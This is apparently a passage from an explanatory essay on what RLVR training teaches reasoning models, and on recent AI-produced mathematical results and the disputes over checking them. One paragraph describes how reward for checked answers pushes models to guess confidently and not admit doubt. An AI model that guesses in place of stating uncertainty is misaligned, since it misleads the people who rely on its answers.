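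Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise its accuracy to 13.2%. Since this word contains no information about the problem, it seems to work as a cue for a better kind of solution, much as Kambhampati would expect. But inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, so those choices must depend on the solution so far. Changing 4% of tokens, or about 250 per solution, can still have a large effect, just as a coach who corrected one in 25 of a beginner's chess moves could help them win many more games.

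In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Each method suited one of two types of puzzle. After RLVR on longer puzzles, versions taught one method levelled off at around 50% or 60%, while versions taught both reached at least 95%, mostly because they learned which one to use for each type of puzzle. The models also got better at carrying out the methods they had been taught, but no new method appeared. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for models that operate a computer through typed commands. Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare, but training changed which sets of skills the model used for its tasks.

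Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), argue that RLVR can teach new skills by combining old ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count this as improving an existing method. The disagreement is partly about words, but experiments have shown when such combinations appear:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.
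- In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made by joining two others raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models could then handle more numbers and formulas of unfamiliar shapes, though some shapes remained difficult.
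- In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped little when the new task also required an operation the model had never practised.

Models seem to learn to combine skills when their training includes some combinations, and can then go further than those examples. There is much less evidence that they invent an operation they lack.

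### Absorbed verdicts or general procedures

Kambhampati argued in 2024 that training a model on solved planning problems just turns planning into retrieval, as practice turns slow thinking into fast thinking. He now thinks, similarly, that reasoning models only have to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like. On this reading, training adds the verifier's verdicts to the model's memory by making it favour the kinds of steps that passed. On the rival reading, training teaches the model a procedure that the successful attempts share.

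Both readings predict better scores on problems like those in training. To separate them, researchers could invent a new type of problem with a clear solution method, train a model on some examples, and test it without a verifier on new and harder ones. Shortcuts should fail on the test problems, and researchers should record the model's method as well as its score. If the model has learned the procedure, it should keep using that procedure on the harder problems, and its accuracy should fall only as much as occasional slips would explain. If it retrieves steps that resemble successful ones, its method and accuracy should both break down as the problems become less familiar.

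Pang and Wang gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the code of a function and an output, and asked for two inputs that would produce it. For example, if a function replaced each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 31 could come from 31, 36, 81 or 86. A model can find these by working out the possibilities for each digit or by trying whole numbers one after another. They trained the model on 18 functions and tested it on others.

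On six new functions of the same kind, the model got about 90% right and used derivation 85% of the time. Memorised answers about particular functions can't explain that. But when the new functions also changed the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6%. The model mostly switched from derivation to trying numbers, often until it ran out of space, so the drop wasn't simply due to more mistakes in the same procedure.

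Pang and Wang then trained another copy on an equal mixture of the original functions and functions with only one possible input for each output. The added problems were less like the test, because each required only one answer. Yet on the harder tests the new model used derivation almost twice as often and was much more accurate. The first model seems to have learned a procedure that worked on new functions, but not learned to rely on it in unfamiliar conditions. Kambhampati could say that retrieval determined when the model used the procedure, but that is a weaker claim than saying the model had no procedure.

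The experiment's main results come from one fairly small model, and another language model classified the methods. The experiment would be worth repeating with a leading model, on functions that the model's developer has never seen.

### Subjects without automatic checks

Many questions people ask, such as why Dana resigned, have no answer that a program can check. Developers would like training on mathematics and code to improve answers to these questions too. Pang and Wang cite several reports that such training improved more general reasoning. They also cite reports that training on games and puzzles raised scores on reasoning tests, though these tests have answers that somebody can mark.

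Zhang, Neubig and Yue studied a simpler kind of transfer, in which the arithmetic stayed the same but the story changed, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. If 0.1% or less of the pretraining data used the new setting, RLVR didn't produce good results there. With 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems. But half of the RLVR problems used the new setting, so the model's answers were checked there too. The experiment shows that RLVR needs enough pretraining data from the new setting, but not what happens in a subject where nobody can supply the rewards.

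Wu and colleagues included factual questions and language comprehension in their tests. Outside mathematics, the second version of ProRL gained the ability to solve 39 questions and lost the ability to solve 113. These counts reflect whether the models could solve a question in a thousand or more attempts, so they are weak evidence of whether a typical single answer improved.

For a question like the one about Dana, people could compare answers from before and after training, but they might prefer the trained model's answer because it looks more carefully worked out, whether or not it is better. Kambhampati similarly argues that it is easy to mistake a language model for a good critic of essays, because nobody can write a sound verifier for them. Forecasts and medical cases partly avoid this problem, since the outcome or the diagnosis sometimes becomes clear later. Researchers could check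 a model's answers against those outcomes before and after training it on mathematics alone, without using the outcomes as rewards.

Training on checked answers may teach a model to try a second approach when the first fails, which is useful in most subjects. But it also favours guessing, unless developers add a reward for admitting doubt. When a mathematics problem has a definite answer, an attempt that ends with "I'm not sure" gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer, while a guess sometimes gets 1. A model that carried the habit of guessing over to Dana's case would name a reason for the resignation when it ought to ask for more information.

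## New mathematical results with and without proof checking

If nobody has proved a theorem before, a model can't have copied the whole proof from its training text. Research mathematics is therefore a harder test than school problems or familiar puzzles. Experts or a proof assistant can check each step of a proposed proof, even though there is no answer key.

Somebody also has to check that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes what followed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful but ordinary piece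 of retrieval, finding published papers that he had missed.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's conjectures. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

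A finer grid does better. Suppose five steps along the grid make one unit. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away. Each point far enough from the edge now has 12 others at unit distance, so there are about 6n pairs. Other spacings give even more, and the best version of this construction has

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

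The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small for any number of points that anyone could draw, since n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, but as n grows it eventually exceeds what the conjecture allows.

The grid construction depends on the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying 2 + i by itself gives 3 + 4i, which corresponds to the point three across and four up. The new proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at unit distance. It uses two tools from algebraic number theory, infinite class field towers and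 Golod–Shafarevich theory, to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew both tools well but were surprised that they mattered for points on a plane.

### A proof checked by people

OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or add software to steer it through proof strategies. Sébastien Bubeck's remark that people don't use Lean when they reason implies that the model didn't use it either. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, to which Bloom and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers contributed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), said the result was the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

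Unlike the critics in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo procedure, the mathematicians checked the proof only after the model had finished. Their check showed that the proof is correct but can't have helped the model find it. However, OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and somebody had to recognise that this attempt had succeeded.

Kambhampati acknowledges the achievement. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine when asked about it. But he objects to the usual explanations of such results. His own explanation, approximate retrieval, has a lot to account for here. The number theory was in the training text, but most experts believed the conjecture that the model refuted, and a model that followed the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it. Some mathematicians, including Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a disproof without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s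 Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

The model might have turned to number theory early, or only after hundreds of other ideas had failed. Readers can't tell which from the published chain of thought, because it is a rewritten summary.

The companion paper gives Bender some support. OpenAI itself says the paper gives a much richer picture than the model's original proof. Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understand the subject better and answered with "a moderated yes". So people supplied part of the result's value, but their goodwill cannot make an invalid step in a proof valid.

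### Systems built around a checker

In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, the model proposes proofs and Lean checks whether they establish the formal statement. Kambhampati recommends this division of labour between a model and a sound verifier, here Lean.

Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao rediscovered or improved solutions to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory by having a language model write programs that constructed candidate solutions. An evaluation program then scored the candidates.

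This suits problems where a better example is itself a result. If the task were to place 20 points so that as many pairs as possible are one unit apart, a program could count those pairs in any proposed arrangement. A record count would be a discovery, even if the model had found it by trying thousands of variations. But the count wouldn't show that the arrangement is the best possible, and it would apply only to 20 points. The unit distance proof covers infinitely many values of n, which no program could check one by one.

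### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), an internal system proved that a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. This is one of the versions the official problem allows, though OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

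About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked in the group that found the proof. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved copies over from other problems, and used Codex, another OpenAI model, to pass useful findings between groups. People therefore did much more to direct this search than they seem to have done for the unit distance problem. The copies took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean.

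They exchanged 2.7 million messages along the way, far more than any person could have read in the time. Like Salvaggio's flocks, but on a much larger scale, they used one another's text without a human reading it, which makes it harder to claim that readers supply the coherence.

In a study published online on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Lean's check had initially seemed to settle whether the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If they did, Lean has checked only the one in the code, and mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the flow breaks down are studying an argument that Lean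 hasn't verified.

The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Their result was for a different set of equations, so the model couldn't have copied a complete proof from it. Still, the dispute shows that we can't be certain an idea is absent from a model's training data just because it is unpublished.

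### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure, which used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give most of the figures below, and the remaining numbers follow from them:

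| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | About 4,000 | |
| Families of results released | 372 | 9% of problems posed |
| Families that OpenAI counts as full solutions | About 234 | 63% of families |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% of families |

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Confirming this is easier for some results than others. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2, and the manuscript's theorem is that none has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room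 for mistranslation. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

Another manuscript is about whether any algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either one.

OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Lean would have rejected a formal proof with that error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative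 as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification.

The number of errors among the rest depends on how well OpenAI screened them. Thousands of these attempts failed, and when most attempts fail, even a careful informal check can let through many wrong proofs. The results without Lean proofs therefore deserve more suspicion than a human expert's unrefereed papers.

Outside experts have examined only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious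 ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at 42% on 29 November.

Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". That reply needs checking as much as the manuscript does, because a language model produced both.

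### A correct theorem and a larger claim

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including one on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A Millennium Prize Problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who released the Lean code and later the manuscript in November.

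Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's claim was "extremely misleading". Under the official problem description, a proof of existence by compactness is sufficient only if it also establishes certain properties of the limit. Such a proof shows, roughly, that a sequence of approximations must have some limit, but may leave unclear what that limit is like. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind and doesn't establish the further properties.

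Woit's complaint is that the theorem is weaker than the announcement suggested. He doesn't say that Lean accepted a false proof. He writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of this material mainly checked whether the code agreed with the manuscript's claims. This check is useful, as the Navier–Stokes case shows, but it can't establish that the claims answer the original question. Woit is an outspoken critic of hype in physics, but anyone can check his complaint by comparing the theorem with the official description.

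### Recombining known ideas

Sceptics often reply that models produce new theorems by combining techniques that people invented, and there is good evidence for this. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One result answered a long-standing question about groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to certain rules. It showed that at least one group cannot be approximated in a particular way by simpler groups.

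Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he read the proof closely. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University was angrier, saying that OpenAI had taken an argument in another of the ten proofs, about packing balls in many dimensions, from his 2016 paper and presented it as new.

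Failing to credit Miller is a serious fault in a research paper, but it isn't evidence that the model can't reason. A student who borrows a lemma without citing it may still understand what follows from it. The complaint does weaken claims that the model's work was original, since part of what looked like its idea was Miller's.

Mathematicians also build new theorems from old techniques. Finding an unnoticed result that follows from two published ideas requires choosing those ideas from an enormous literature, adapting them, and proving whatever is needed to connect them. Bender and colleagues' phrase "haphazardly stitching together" describes this poorly, because most combinations of mathematical statements prove nothing. "Stitching together" without the adverb is fairer. Leech and colleagues are unimpressed by the originality of the zeta proof, whose main contribution is to make two existing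 methods compatible, although no mathematician had managed to do that.

Kambhampati can say that models propose combinations and checkers select the good ones. This explanation fits well if the model tries a great many combinations and nearly all fail, but less well if the model often recognises the promising ones itself. Scientific American credits the model's "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces", which fits the first possibility, but Arul Shankar, a number theorist quoted by OpenAI, thinks the unit distance proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". They may both be right, since they are discussing different proofs. Researchers would need to see the failed attempts to choose between these explanations in a given case.

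### Attempts that failed

When OpenAI announced the ten results in August, it put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release did include the total, roughly 4,000 problems, but Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well as their number. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions, because they seem too specific for anybody at OpenAI to have thought of. If so, the 9% success rate may partly reflect a choice of questions that suited the model.

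Problems that outsiders choose in advance give a clearer picture of how often a model succeeds. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the company ran a model on all ten problems of a research-level challenge set by leading mathematicians and shared its attempts. But ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate. Suppose someone picked 100 open problems before the model saw any of them, and it solved three. That would be impressive if mathematicians had tried those three and failed, but a reader who saw only the three proofs would badly overestimate the model's success rate.

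The failures don't affect whether the unit distance proof is correct, but they do affect what the successes show about how the model works. The chance of writing a valid long proof by luck is negligible, even over many attempts, so a low success rate doesn't show that the successes were accidents. It does show that the model's ability depends heavily on the problem, and that output presented as a proof is weak evidence of a valid one unless the model can distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones.

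A full list of failures could also help test the retrieval account. If models mainly retrieve and adapt, they should succeed most often where closely related papers already contain the necessary ideas, and fail where a proof needs a new idea, even if the proof is short. Mathematicians could look for this pattern as people solve the problems the model missed. The unit distance result would be a difficult case for the retrieval account because its ideas came from distant parts of mathematics, but one result isn't enough to establish a pattern.
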